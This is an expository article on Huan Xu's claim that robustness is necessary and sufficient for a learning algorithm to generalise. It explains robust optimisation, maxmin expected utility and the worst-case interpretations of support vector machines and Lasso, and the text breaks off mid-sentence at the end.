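# Robustness as a necessary condition for successful machine learning

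## What it means for a learning algorithm to succeed

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule for prediction from examples instead of a person writing the rule. To build a spam filter, for example, a learning algorithm takes emails that people have marked as spam or wanted and returns a rule for sorting unmarked emails. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when such a rule will do as well on new cases as on the examples it was derived from.

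Robustness, in the broadest sense, means that a modest change in circumstances does little harm to the result. In 2009 Huan Xu, then a doctoral student in electrical engineering at McGill University, argued that robustness is a necessary and sufficient condition for a learning algorithm to work at all. Engineers often treat it as a desirable extra instead. They want a filter to be accurate first, and to cope with misspelled words or mislabelled examples second.

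### Origin of the claim

In his thesis, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Xu (2009) approached learning from robust optimisation, a method that chooses the decision with the best worst-case outcome. He had found that two popular learning algorithms were instances of that method and suspected that this was no coincidence, and he titled the eighth chapter "All Learning is Robust".

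Learning theorists already had two main ways of proving that an algorithm's performance would carry over to new data. They could bound the richness of the set of rules the algorithm chooses from, or show that removing or changing one training example barely changes the algorithm's output. Xu objected that both give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. For example, nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new case by looking at the most similar stored examples, choose from a set of unbounded richness and can still perform well on new data. Xu knew of a necessary and sufficient condition only for algorithms that pick the rule with the lowest error on the training data, and he proposed robustness as the condition for all other algorithms.

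Xu and his thesis adviser, Shie Mannor, then turned the chapter into a paper, *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010). They released a preprint on 13 May 2010 and presented the conference version at COLT, the annual Conference on Learning Theory, the same year. The journal version appeared in *Machine Learning*, online in November 2011 and in print in 2012. It added the proofs that the conference paper had left out, new results for data from a Markov chain (a process in which each example depends on the one before) and a longer comparison with rival approaches. What the thesis calls robustness is called "weak robustness" in the papers, where "robustness" refers to a stricter property.

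The claim is equally ambitious in the thesis and the journal paper. The thesis abstract describes robustness as essential to "successful" learning (quotation marks in the original), and the journal abstract describes it as "required for learning algorithms to work". Whether the claim is right depends on what "work" means, and learning theory has at least three precise meanings for it.

### Samples, loss and risk

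An example z is a single piece of data. In the spam case, it pairs the text of an email (the input) with the mark "spam" or "wanted" (the label). A training sample s = (s₁, …, sₙ) consists of n examples. The standard assumption is that they are independent draws from one distribution μ, which the algorithm is not given. A predictor h assigns a label to every possible input. A learning algorithm A, or learner, turns each sample s into a predictor A(s) from some class H of candidates.

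A loss function l(h, z) measures how badly h does on z. The simplest one equals 1 when the predictor gives the wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one. Two averages of the loss carry most of the theory:

- The *risk* R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from μ. With the 0–1 loss it is the probability of an error.
- The *empirical risk* Rₙ(h) = (1/n) Σ l(h, sᵢ) is the average loss of h on the training sample.

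The user cares about risk but can't observe it directly, because μ is unknown. Empirical risk is observable, and it is a good estimate of risk for a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the probability that the two differ by at least ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²) for a loss between 0 and 1. With 1,000 emails and ε = 0.05, this probability is less than 1.4 per cent.

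A learner chooses its predictor after receiving the data, so the predictor may fit the sample well partly by chance. Its empirical risk therefore typically underestimates its true risk, especially when the sample is small. This matters most for *empirical risk minimisation*, the strategy of choosing the predictor in H with the lowest empirical risk, because it favours predictors whose empirical risk is low by chance.

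Some error may be unavoidable. If 70 per cent of a newsletter's recipients want it and 30 per cent mark it as spam, any predictor that uses only the text misclassifies at least 30 per cent of the copies. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest risk any predictor can reach on a given distribution. The best predictor in H may have a higher risk if H is too narrow to contain a good rule.

### Generalisation, consistency and learnability

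A learner *generalises* if the risk of its predictor does not exceed the empirical risk in the limit of large samples:

lim sup [R(A(s)) − Rₙ(A(s))] ≤ 0 as n → ∞.

This is the sense of success in Xu's theorem. The thesis and the conference paper use the one-sided condition above, while in the journal version Xu and Mannor require the absolute difference between risk and empirical risk to vanish. The two definitions differ only in unusual cases. For example, if no email ever occurs twice, a learner could produce a predictor that mislabels every training email and labels everything else "wanted". Its empirical risk is 1 and its risk is lower, so it generalises in the one-sided sense but not in the two-sided one.

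If a learner generalises, a small training error implies a small error on new data, but the training error need not be small. For example, a learner could ignore its data and always return the same predictor, say "nothing is spam". If half of all emails are spam, its risk is 1/2. Its empirical risk is the share of spam in the sample, which also tends to 1/2 as the sample grows. The learner generalises perfectly under either definition, yet it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

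This learner fails to be *consistent* whenever H contains a better hypothesis. A learner is consistent on a distribution if its risk converges to the best achievable risk as the sample grows. "Best" can mean the lowest risk in H or the Bayes risk, which is more demanding when H is narrow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2009) warn in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* that some authors reserve "consistent" for learners that also generalise.

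Neither generalisation nor consistency implies the other. The constant predictor generalises without being consistent. A consistent learner can fail to generalise if we again make its predictor wrong on the training emails. If no email recurs, its risk stays where it was, close to the best, while its empirical risk rises to 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise describe a learning rule that is consistent on every distribution and does not generalise. Under the one-sided definition, a consistent learner fails to generalise only if its training error is misleadingly low, and such learners also exist.

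There is a bridge between the two. Suppose a learner generalises and its empirical risk also approaches the minimum over H. Let h* be the best predictor in H (if no single one is best, one arbitrarily close to it will do). Up to terms that vanish as n grows,

R(A(s)) ≤ Rₙ(A(s)) ≤ Rₙ(h*) = R(h*).

The first step uses generalisation, the second uses near-minimal training error, and the third uses the law of large numbers, which applies because h* does not depend on the sample. So the learner is consistent within H. The constant predictor fails at the second step. Xu and Mannor regard it as straightforward that generalisation and near-minimal training error imply consistency, but both published versions of their paper leave open whether robustness is necessary for consistency. Their theorem covers only generalisation, which is much less than the word "work" suggests.

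*Learnability* is a property of a problem, meaning a class H together with a loss, and not of an algorithm. In the definition of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a problem is learnable if there is one algorithm A and one sequence ε(n) falling to zero such that, for every distribution μ,

E[R(A(s))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n),

where the expectation runs over samples of size n and the infimum over h in H. The demanding part is the single sequence. Consistency on every distribution allows the speed of convergence to depend on the distribution, and learnability does not. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) gives a looser formulation, on which a class is learnable if a consistent algorithm for it exists, and leaves the rate unstated.

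An example shows how much the rate matters. Let H contain every possible predictor. Fix a sample size n, and consider a world with 100n equally likely emails, each with a correct label. The sample includes at most 1 per cent of the labels and carries no information about the rest. Averaged over all the ways of labelling the emails, any algorithm errs on half of those it has not received. For at least one labelling, its expected risk is therefore at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, although H contains a perfect predictor. The same argument works for every n, so no sequence ε(n) that falls to zero can bound the expected risk for all distributions. Yet in any one of these worlds, a learner that memorises labels reaches zero risk, because a growing sample eventually includes every email. The learner is therefore consistent in each such world, even though the problem is not learnable.

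Narrower classes can be learnable. The classical result for classification with two labels is that a class is learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is finite, meaning there is a limit to the number of points its predictors can label in every possible combination. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, call characterising learnability the most basic question of statistical learning theory. Xu and Mannor studied generalisation instead, partly because they considered learnability too strong a requirement for their purpose, since it excludes the class of all measurable predictors.

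### Two readings of "necessary"

A condition is sufficient for success if everything that meets it succeeds, and necessary if nothing succeeds without it. Xu claimed both for robustness, in the form of a theorem that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust. The sufficient half is useful for proving that a particular algorithm will perform as measured. The necessary half is the bolder one, and people can mean two different things by it:

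1. Every successful learner is robust.
2. Whenever success is possible at all, some robust learner succeeds.

The first claim is that every successful learner is robust, so a single successful but fragile learner refutes it. The second is that every problem some learner can solve can also be solved by a robust learner. A successful but fragile learner refutes this claim only if no robust learner can solve the same problem. The first claim therefore implies the second, but not the reverse.

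In supervised classification, empirical risk minimisation can learn every learnable problem, so it is "necessary" in the second sense but not the first. A learner that discards half of its sample and minimises the error on the rest will usually not have the lowest error on the full sample, but it will still converge to the best predictor in the class, only more slowly.

If the first reading holds, showing that an algorithm lacks robustness proves that it fails. If only the second holds, a designer can consider only robust algorithms and still solve every solvable problem, though perhaps with more data or computing time. But the designer can't tell whether an existing algorithm fails from its lack of robustness alone.

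### What may change

A claim that an algorithm is "robust" must also specify what change it is robust to. In Xu's theorem, the change is scoring the finished predictor on a fresh sample instead of the training sample, but researchers have used the word for at least four other changes. Someone may remove or replace one training example. An adversary or a faulty process may corrupt a fraction of the training data, say five emails in every hundred. A spammer may alter a test input after training, for instance by misspelling the words that mark the message as spam. And the test distribution may differ from the training distribution, as when a company installs a filter that another company trained on its own mail.

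Whether robustness is necessary therefore has to be settled separately for each combination of a sense of success and a kind of change, and extending a proof from one combination to another takes further argument. Even the constant predictor is robust to some changes but not others. Its answer stays the same after any change to the training data or any misspelling in a message, but its risk rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if the share of spam rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

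## Robust decision making and its use in learning theory

Xu came to learning theory from the more general problem of making good decisions without knowing their parameters exactly. Robust optimisation is one way to handle that problem. It also suggests a link between robustness and learning, since a learner never knows the distribution its predictor will face.

### From the nominal problem to the worst case

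A decision problem consists of a decision π, a parameter ξ outside the decision maker's control, and a utility u(π, ξ). Often the decision maker has only an estimate ξ₀ of the parameter, because measurements are noisy, the sample is small or the model leaves something out. The *nominal* problem treats the estimate as the truth:

maximise u(π, ξ₀) over π.

Suppose a shopkeeper has to order perishable goods before learning the demand. Each unit costs €6, sells for €10 and is worthless if unsold. For an order of q units and demand ξ, the profit is u(q, ξ) = 10·min(q, ξ) − 6q. Based on past sales, the shopkeeper expects a demand of 100, so the nominal solution is to order 100 units, for an expected profit of €400. If demand is only 60, the profit is zero.

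Robust optimisation replaces the estimate with an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every parameter value that the decision has to withstand. For each decision, one finds the worst outcome over U, and then one chooses the decision whose worst outcome is best:

maximise over π the value of min u(π, ξ), with ξ ranging over U.

With costs in place of utilities, this becomes a min-max problem, which is the more common name. If the shopkeeper thinks demand will lie between 60 and 140, the worst case for any order is a demand of 60. An order of 60 guarantees €240. Each unit above 60 would lower the guarantee by €6, and each unit below 60 would lower it by €4, so 60 is the robust order.

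Many problems also have constraints, such as a budget or a load a bridge must bear. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) count a decision as feasible only if it meets the constraints for every parameter value in U, and they rank feasible decisions by the value each one guarantees. Xu's formulation covers the same cases by setting the utility of an infeasible decision to minus infinity.

Two older methods deal with uncertain parameters differently. Sensitivity analysis solves the nominal problem and then calculates how much worse the result would be if the estimate were slightly wrong. The shopkeeper would learn that each missing customer costs €10, but not what to order instead. Stochastic programming treats ξ as random with a known distribution and maximises expected utility. If demand were uniformly distributed between 60 and 140, the best order would be 92 units, with an expected profit of €304,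 while the robust order would still yield only €240. But decision makers rarely know the distribution, and even when they do, finding the best decision can take too much computation.

Robust optimisation needs only an uncertainty set U, which is often easier to justify than a distribution. Xu suggests that its computational advantage matters even more in practice. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011), a survey of the field, also focuses on computation. Soyster was among the first to study such problems explicitly, in the 1970s. He considered linear programs, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear, and let whole columns of the constraint matrix vary within sets. Interest grew in the late 1990s through the work of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and colleagues, and Bertsimas and Sim. They showed that the robust versions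 of many problems, including linear programs, can still be solved in polynomial time when U is a polyhedron or an ellipsoid.

### The price of guarding against the worst

Later researchers criticised Soyster's solutions as too conservative, and the same criticism applies to worst-case methods generally. For example, the shopkeeper's robust order depends only on the lowest demand in the set. The order would be the same if the set contained only 60 and 140 instead of the whole interval between them, and it stays the same even if demand is nearly always close to 100.

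Shrinking the set raises the guaranteed profit, but the guarantee then holds only inside the smaller set. With demand between 80 and 120, the robust order is 80 and the guarantee is €320. If demand falls to 60, the profit is €120, half of what the cautious order would have earned. Bertsimas and Sim proposed sets whose size a user can adjust to reach a chosen probability of protection, for example by limiting how many parameters may deviate at once. A shopkeeper with ten products could then prepare for low demand in any three of them rather than in all ten.

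Conservatism is especially harmful when someone makes a long sequence of decisions, because a worst-case analysis assumes that all parameter errors do harm, while errors in different parameters tend to cancel out. For such problems Xu proposed two nested sets. The parameter certainly lies in the outer set, and it lies in the inner set with probability at least λ. The decision maker then maximises expected utility under the worst distribution that meets these two conditions. If the shopkeeper's outer set runs from 60 to 140, the inner set runs from 80 to 120, and λ is 0.9, the worst distribution puts probability 0.9 on a demand of 80 and 0.1 on a demand of 60. The best order is 80, with an expected profit of €300 under that distribution. At λ = 0, the method becomes ordinary robust optimisation.

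### Maxmin expected utility

The nested sets introduce a worst case over distributions instead of parameter values. The standard justification for this comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989).

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment with two urns. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A subject can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people are indifferent between the colours in each urn but prefer either bet on A to either bet on B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because black and red in urn B would each need a probability below 1/2, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

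In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the subject considers a set of possible distributions for urn B and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If utility is proportional to money and the probability of black could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on B is worth $40, while each bet on A is worth $50.

To derive this rule from more basic principles, they consider preferences between *acts*. An act f assigns a lottery f(s) over outcomes to every state of the world s. For urn B, the states are the two colours of the drawn ball. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. Mixing acts f and g with weight α gives, in each state, the lottery that pays out f(s) with probability α and g(s) otherwise. There are six axioms:

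- *Weak order:* the preferences rank every pair of acts and are transitive.
- *Certainty-independence:* f is better than g exactly when a mixture of f with a constant act h is better than the same mixture of g with h.
- *Continuity:* if f is better than g and g better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- *Monotonicity:* if f(s) is at least as good as g(s) in every state, f is at least as good as g.
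- *Uncertainty aversion:* if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- *Non-degeneracy:* at least one act is strictly better than another.

Classical expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, in which h may be any act. Ellsberg's subjects violate it. They are indifferent between betting on black and betting on red in urn B, so under the classical axiom an equal mixture of the two bets would be no better than either. But the mixture wins with probability 1/2 whichever ball is drawn, just like a bet on urn A, which the subjects prefer to either bet on urn B. Mixing the two bets hedges against the uncertainty about urn B, which mixing with a constant act cannot do. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore restrict the axiom to constant acts and use uncertainty aversion to account for the value of hedging.

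Their theorem is that preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions over states such that f is at least as good as g exactly when

min E_P[u(f)] ≥ min E_P[u(g)], with each minimum taken over P in C.

The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The set C is unique exactly when the preferences also satisfy non-degeneracy.

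The proof constructs C from the preferences. On constant acts, the axioms imply the classical ones, which give u. Every act is exactly as good as some constant act, whose utility is taken as the original act's value. This value is a function I(a) of the list a of the act's utilities, one for each state. By certainty-independence, adding a constant to every utility in the list adds the same constant to I, and multiplying the list by a positive number multiplies I by the same number. Uncertainty aversion then gives I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). Since I is also monotone, a separating-hyperplane argument gives, for each list b, a distribution under which the average of b equals I(b) and the average of any list a is at least I(a). The set C is the smallest closed convex set that contains all these distributions, and I(a) is the minimum average of a over the distributions in C.

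A person's preferences determine C, but the axioms allow many different preferences. One person may treat urn B as certainly half black, another may allow any share from 0.4 to 0.6, and a third any share at all. They value a bet on B at $50, $40 and $0 respectively, and all three satisfy every axiom. The first maximises ordinary expected utility, so the axioms permit caution without requiring it. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider reading C as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their rule then becomes the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, but someone still has to specify the set.

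Xu states a simpler version of the theorem for finitely many parameter values. An action is a list of numerical outcomes a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each parameter value, and V(a) measures how good the action is. Because V(a) is a number, the ranking of actions is automatically complete and transitive. The remaining axioms correspond to Gilboa and Schmeidler's: V is quasi-concave (uncertainty aversion), V increases with every outcome (monotonicity), and mixing an action with a constant one mixes their values in the same proportion (certainty-independence). Xu concludes that V(a) is the minimum of E_p[a] over a closed convex set of distributions p.

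The theorem is slightly too strong as stated, because it also needs the condition that a constant outcome α has the value α. For example, the function V(a) = min aᵢ + 1 satisfies all three axioms but assigns the value 6 to an action whose outcome is always 5, even though the expected outcome is 5 under every distribution. This does not affect the choice between actions, because adding 1 to every value leaves their order unchanged.

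### From worst points to worst distributions

Robust optimisation uses a worst case over points, and maxmin expected utility a worst case over distributions. Theorem 2.2 of the thesis connects them. For a function u and a set Z of parameter values,

inf u(x) over x in Z = inf E_ν[u(x)] over all distributions ν with ν(Z) = 1.

An average over Z cannot be lower than the lowest value on Z, and a distribution concentrated on the worst point (or arbitrarily close to it) attains that value. Ordinary robust optimisation is therefore maxmin expected utility with C equal to the set of all distributions on Z. Xu presents this as an axiomatic justification of robust optimisation, which had lacked one. The axioms allow this choice of C but do not favour it over a smaller set or a single distribution.

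Theorem 2.3 is the version that matters for learning. It applies to n sets Z₁, …, Zₙ in the same space, which may overlap. Let 𝒫ₙ contain every distribution ν such that, for any k of the sets, the union of those k sets has probability at least k/n. Then

(1/n) Σ inf u(x) over x in Zᵢ = inf E_ν[u(x)] over ν in 𝒫ₙ.

The condition on ν means that one can divide its probability into n equal portions and place the i-th portion entirely inside Zᵢ. The average of u over that portion is at least the lowest value of u on Zᵢ, so the right side cannot be smaller than the left. Conversely, putting probability 1/n on the worst point of each set gives a distribution in 𝒫ₙ under which the average of u equals the left side. If a set has no worst point, one can use a point where u is close to its infimum on that set.

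For example, let u(x) = x, Z₁ = [0, 1] and Z₂ = [2, 4]. The lowest values of u on these sets are 0 and 2, so the left side is 1. The sets do not overlap, so every ν in 𝒫₂ puts probability exactly 1/2 on each. The lowest expectation on the right side is therefore ½·0 + ½·2 = 1, reached by dividing the probability equally between the points 0 and 2. Theorem 2.2 applied to the union of the two sets gives a more extreme worst case, 0, because it does not require each set to have a share of the probability, so all of it may sit at 0.

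In both theorems, the set of distributions depends only on the sets of points, not on u. The equality therefore holds for all candidate decisions at once, so the best decision against the worst points is also best against the worst distribution.

### The training sample as an uncertain parameter

For a learner that seeks low risk, the uncertain parameter is the distribution μ. Its natural estimate is the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each training example. Empirical risk minimisation solves the nominal problem for that estimate. Like the order of 100 units, its solution may be excellent for the estimated parameter but poor for the true one. Xu therefore describes such overfitting as optimism. It occurs because empirical averages may not converge to expectations uniformly across all candidates, even if they converge for each one.

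Here the training data may be perfectly accurate. Earlier work on robust learning dealt with noise in the recorded examples, but a finite sample of flawless records still leaves the distribution uncertain. Xu proposed to allow for this by surrounding each training example sᵢ with a small set Zᵢ and minimising the average of the worst losses in these sets:

Wₙ(h) = (1/n) Σ sup l(h, z) over z in Zᵢ.

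By Theorem 2.3, with losses in place of utilities, Wₙ(h) is also the highest expected loss of h over the distributions in 𝒫ₙ.

A spam filter that memorises its training sample can have zero empirical risk but a high worst-case loss. Suppose the filter describes each email by a few continuous measurements and answers "spam" only when these exactly match those of a training spam, and "wanted" otherwise. If no spam shares its measurements with a wanted email, the filter's empirical risk is zero. Now let Zᵢ contain all measurements within a small distance of those of email i, with the same label. Every set around a spam email contains points that the filter labels "wanted", so the filter's worst-case average loss is at least the share of spam in the sample, say one half. A filter that separates the two kinds of email by a margin has zero worst-case loss if the sets are small enough.

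To show that this leads to a good choice on the true distribution, Xu used a kernel density estimate, which spreads the 1/n probability of each example evenly over a small box around it. If Zᵢ is that box, the estimate ν̂ₙ belongs to 𝒫ₙ, because each box receives its share. If μ has a density and the half-width cₙ of the boxes tends to zero slowly enough that n·cₙᵈ tends to infinity, where d is the number of dimensions, ν̂ₙ converges to μ. Let dₙ be the integrated absolute difference between the two densities, let losses lie between 0 and B, let hₙ minimise Wₙ over the class H, and let h* have the lowest risk in H. Then

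R(hₙ) ≤ E_ν̂ₙ[l(hₙ, z)] + B·dₙ ≤ Wₙ(hₙ) + B·dₙ ≤ Wₙ(h*) + B·dₙ.

The first step replaces the true distribution with the estimate, which adds an error of at most B·dₙ. The second holds because ν̂ₙ is one of the distributions over which Wₙ takes the worst case, and the third because hₙ minimises Wₙ. If the loss of h* varies smoothly with the example, Wₙ(h*) approaches the risk of h* as the boxes shrink, and the learner is then consistent within H.

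Xu gave a proof of this kind for Lasso, a linear regression method that is itself an instance of robust optimisation. The proof applies in the limit of large samples and guarantees little at realistic sample sizes. With d = 100, the boxes must shrink more slowly than n^(−1/100), which is still about 0.87 at a million examples. Proofs that use the specific form of a method can give stronger guarantees.

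### What the argument leaves open

The argument gives a learner a reason to prepare for distributions other than the empirical one, and a method that succeeds under stated conditions, but it does not establish that every good learner uses that method. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern the consistency of a person's preferences, not whether the resulting choices turn out well. Theorems 2.2 and 2.3 are identities that hold for any sets, including sets unrelated to the true distribution.

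The claim can also become trivial. If every Zᵢ contains only the training example sᵢ, then 𝒫ₙ contains only the empirical distribution and the robust problem is empirical risk minimisation. Every empirical risk minimiser is therefore a case of robust optimisation, including those that overfit badly. Describing a method as robust optimisation is informative only if the uncertainty set must also meet some condition, such as containing distributions that converge to the true one in the sense of the proof above.

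That condition, however, excludes some successful learners. Suppose H contains two spam filters, fixed in advance, and the learner picks the one with fewer errors on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the filters' sample error rates converge to their true error rates, so the learner eventually picks the better filter. Yet its uncertainty set contains only the empirical distribution, which puts all its probability on n points. If μ has a density, those points have probability zero under μ, so the integrated difference between μ and the empirical distribution does not shrink as n grows. The learner succeeds because it compares only two filters, without any protection against other distributions.

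Choosing a predictor by its worst-case performance is therefore sufficient for success under suitable conditions, but not necessary. To prove that robustness is necessary for any algorithm to succeed, Xu had to define robustness by how the finished predictor performs, regardless of the criterion used to choose it.

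## Support vector machines and Lasso as worst-case optimisation

The support vector machine, which sorts examples into two classes, and Lasso, which predicts a number, are the two algorithms that Xu had recognised as instances of robust optimisation. Both minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. This penalty is a form of *regularisation*, which means any change to empirical risk minimisation that discourages overfitting. The usual explanation is that the penalty helps by limiting the richness of the set of candidate predictors. Xu, Mannor and Constantine Caramanis of the University of Texas at Austin found another explanation, that the penalty equals the extra loss that the worst small change to the training data would cause.

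### Support vector machines

Suppose a spam filter describes each email by a vector x of d measurements, and the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for wanted mail. A linear classifier gives the email a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and answers "spam" if the score is positive. To choose w and b, a support vector machine uses the *hinge loss*:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

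The hinge loss is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. A misclassified email has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is never lower than the number of training errors. The algorithm minimises

c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. An email with a score of exactly 1 lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes, so a penalty on ‖w‖ favours a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. The standard version squares the norm, which gives the same classifiers for a suitably changed c.

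Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, removed the penalty and let an imaginary adversary move the training inputs instead. The adversary replaces each xᵢ with xᵢ − δᵢ and has a total budget of Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. If no linear classifier separates the two classes without error, then for every w and b

max over δ of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) = Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖*.

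Here ‖w‖* is the *dual norm*, the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. If ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ, ‖w‖* is the Euclidean length of w. If ‖δ‖ is the largest absolute change to any single measurement, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

To prove the equality, fix w and b. Moving xᵢ by δᵢ changes its score by at most ‖w‖*·‖δᵢ‖, so its hinge loss rises by at most that amount, and the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖*. To reach this limit, the adversary needs an example whose hinge loss is already positive, because only then does all movement in the wrong direction add to the loss. When the classes are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one example, which therefore has positive hinge loss. The adversary uses the whole budget on that example and raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖*. The two sides are therefore equal for every w and b,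 so the same classifier minimises both.

For instance, no threshold separates the three examples (x, y) = (2, +1), (1, −1) and (−1, +1), because the negative example lies between the positive ones. With w = 1 and b = 0, the scores are 2, 1 and −1, and the hinge losses are 0, 2 and 2, for a total of 4. With c = 0.5, the penalty brings the total to 4.5. The adversary reaches the same total by moving the second input from 1 to 1.5, which raises its hinge loss to 2.5. Moving the first input from 2 to 1.5 would not increase the loss, because its score would still exceed 1.

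Earlier robust classifiers had no shared budget and let every example move by up to c at the same time. In the example, the adversary could then move the second and third inputs by 0.5 each, for a total loss of 5. With n examples, the extra loss can reach n·c‖w‖*, which makes the classifier very cautious. Xu and colleagues say this is why ordinary regularised classifiers often did better than the earlier robust ones when the noise was not adversarial.

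The equality also gives c a physical meaning as a limit on the total disturbance of the data. If the total disturbance stays below c with 95 per cent probability, the penalised loss is, with the same probability, an upper bound on the hinge loss after the disturbance. A user who has only a probability distribution for the total disturbance can set c to its mean, because the penalty is proportional to c. But a user cannot tell from the penalty which disturbance the algorithm guards against. The equality also holds if the adversary may move only one example, by up to c, because the worst attack can always put the whole budget on one example.

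### Separable classes

When a linear classifier can separate the classes, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Take the examples (2, +1) and (−2, −1), again with c = 0.5. For w = 1 and b = 0, both hinge losses are zero and stay at zero if either input moves by 0.5. The worst-case loss is therefore 0, while the penalised loss is 0.5.

The two objectives can also lead to different classifiers. The worst-case loss is zero for any boundary more than 0.5 away from both inputs, if w is large enough. For example, w = 2 and b = −2 put the boundary at 1, much closer to the positive example. The penalised loss has a single minimum at w = 0.5 and b = 0, which puts the boundary halfway between the examples. So for separable data, the worst-case problem no longer explains why a support vector machine produces the widest margin.

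This gap affects many practical uses of the algorithm. A *kernel* support vector machine maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a feature space with many more dimensions and looks for a linear classifier there. The equality still holds if the adversary moves the points Φ(xᵢ) instead of the inputs, but again only for non-separable points. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the points are separable unless the same input occurs with both labels. The upper bound still holds for separable points, and it is enough for the consistency proof.

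### Lasso

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of p features, such as floor area and age. Let X be a table with one row for each of n houses and one column for each feature, y the list of prices and v the list of weights. The vector y − Xv contains the prediction errors, or residuals, and ordinary least squares chooses the v that minimises its Euclidean length, ‖y − Xv‖₂.

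Lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", adds a penalty on ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Robert Tibshirani introduced it under this name in 1996. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that Lasso sets some weights to exactly zero, so it selects features as well as shrinking their weights.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave the adversary a separate budget for each feature. The adversary may add any vector δⱼ with ‖δⱼ‖₂ ≤ c to column j of the table, whatever happens in the other columns. With Δ for the table of all these changes, the worst case is

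max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)v‖₂ = ‖y − Xv‖₂ + c‖v‖₁.

The changes add −Σ vⱼδⱼ to the residual vector. By the triangle inequality, this lengthens the vector by at most Σ |vⱼ|·‖δⱼ‖₂, which is at most c‖v‖₁. The adversary reaches this limit by making every term −vⱼδⱼ point in the same direction as the residual vector. Let u be the unit vector in that direction (or any unit vector if the residuals are all zero), and set δⱼ = −c·u if vⱼ is positive and δⱼ = c·u if it is negative. Each column then adds c|vⱼ| to the length of the residual vector.

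Suppose two houses have residuals (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and let v = (2, −1) and c = 0.1. The worst changes are (−0.06, −0.08) in the first column and (0.06, 0.08) in the second. The new residuals are (3.18, 4.24), with length 5.3, which equals 5 + 0.1 × (|2| + |−1|). Unlike the result for support vector machines, the equality needs no condition on the data.

The usual Lasso minimises ½‖y − Xv‖₂² + λ‖v‖₁, while the unsquared version minimises ‖y − Xv‖₂ + c‖v‖₁. Both produce the same solutions, but with different penalty coefficients. At a minimum with non-zero residuals, the slope of the unsquared length is the slope of half its square divided by the length itself, so the coefficients match when λ = c·‖y − Xv‖₂, evaluated at the solution. If the residuals have length 5, then c = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, but the same c may correspond to a different λ on another data set. *The Trimmed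 Lasso* (2017) squares the loss inside the worst-case problem, which leaves the best v unchanged because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers.

Here, "robust" means protected against bounded changes in the features. *The Trimmed Lasso* contrasts this with robust statistics, which deals with gross errors in part of the data, such as a price with two extra zeros.

### Why column-wise changes produce zero weights

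The separate budgets also explain why Lasso drops features. A single feature with column a can help to predict y only through the component of a along y, which has length |a·y|/‖y‖₂. If this length is less than c, the adversary can remove that component. The remaining column is perpendicular to y, so any non-zero weight on it makes the residual vector longer, and the robust choice is a weight of zero.

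For example, let y = (3, 4) and a = (1, −0.5). The useful part of a has length (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Lasso gives the feature zero weight if c = 0.3, but not if c = 0.1.

Xu and colleagues extend this argument to many features. If the adversary can change a group of features so that a robust solution exists without them, then the original problem also has a solution that gives those features zero weight. This applies to features that are within a distance c of being perpendicular to the target and to all the relevant features.

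The result depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. If the adversary has a single limit for the whole table, so that the squares of all the changes add up to at most c², the penalty becomes c‖v‖₂, the Euclidean length of v. Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret showed this in 1997. Under this penalty, a small weight on an additional feature adds very little. With c = 1, changing v from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) raises the Euclidean penalty by about 0.005 and the Lasso penalty by 0.1. A slightly useful feature often improves the fit enough to offset the first increase but not the second. So robustness does not lead to zero weights in general, and Lasso's zeros come from protecting each feature separately.

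### From robustness to consistency

These equalities concern only the training data. To explain success on new data, one also has to show that new examples look like slightly changed training examples. Xu and colleagues do this for support vector machines by pairing examples. They imagine n test examples from the same distribution as the n training examples, and pair a test example with a training example if both have the same label and lie within a distance c of each other. Let γ be the share of test examples without a partner. If all inputs lie in a bounded region, then for every w and b,

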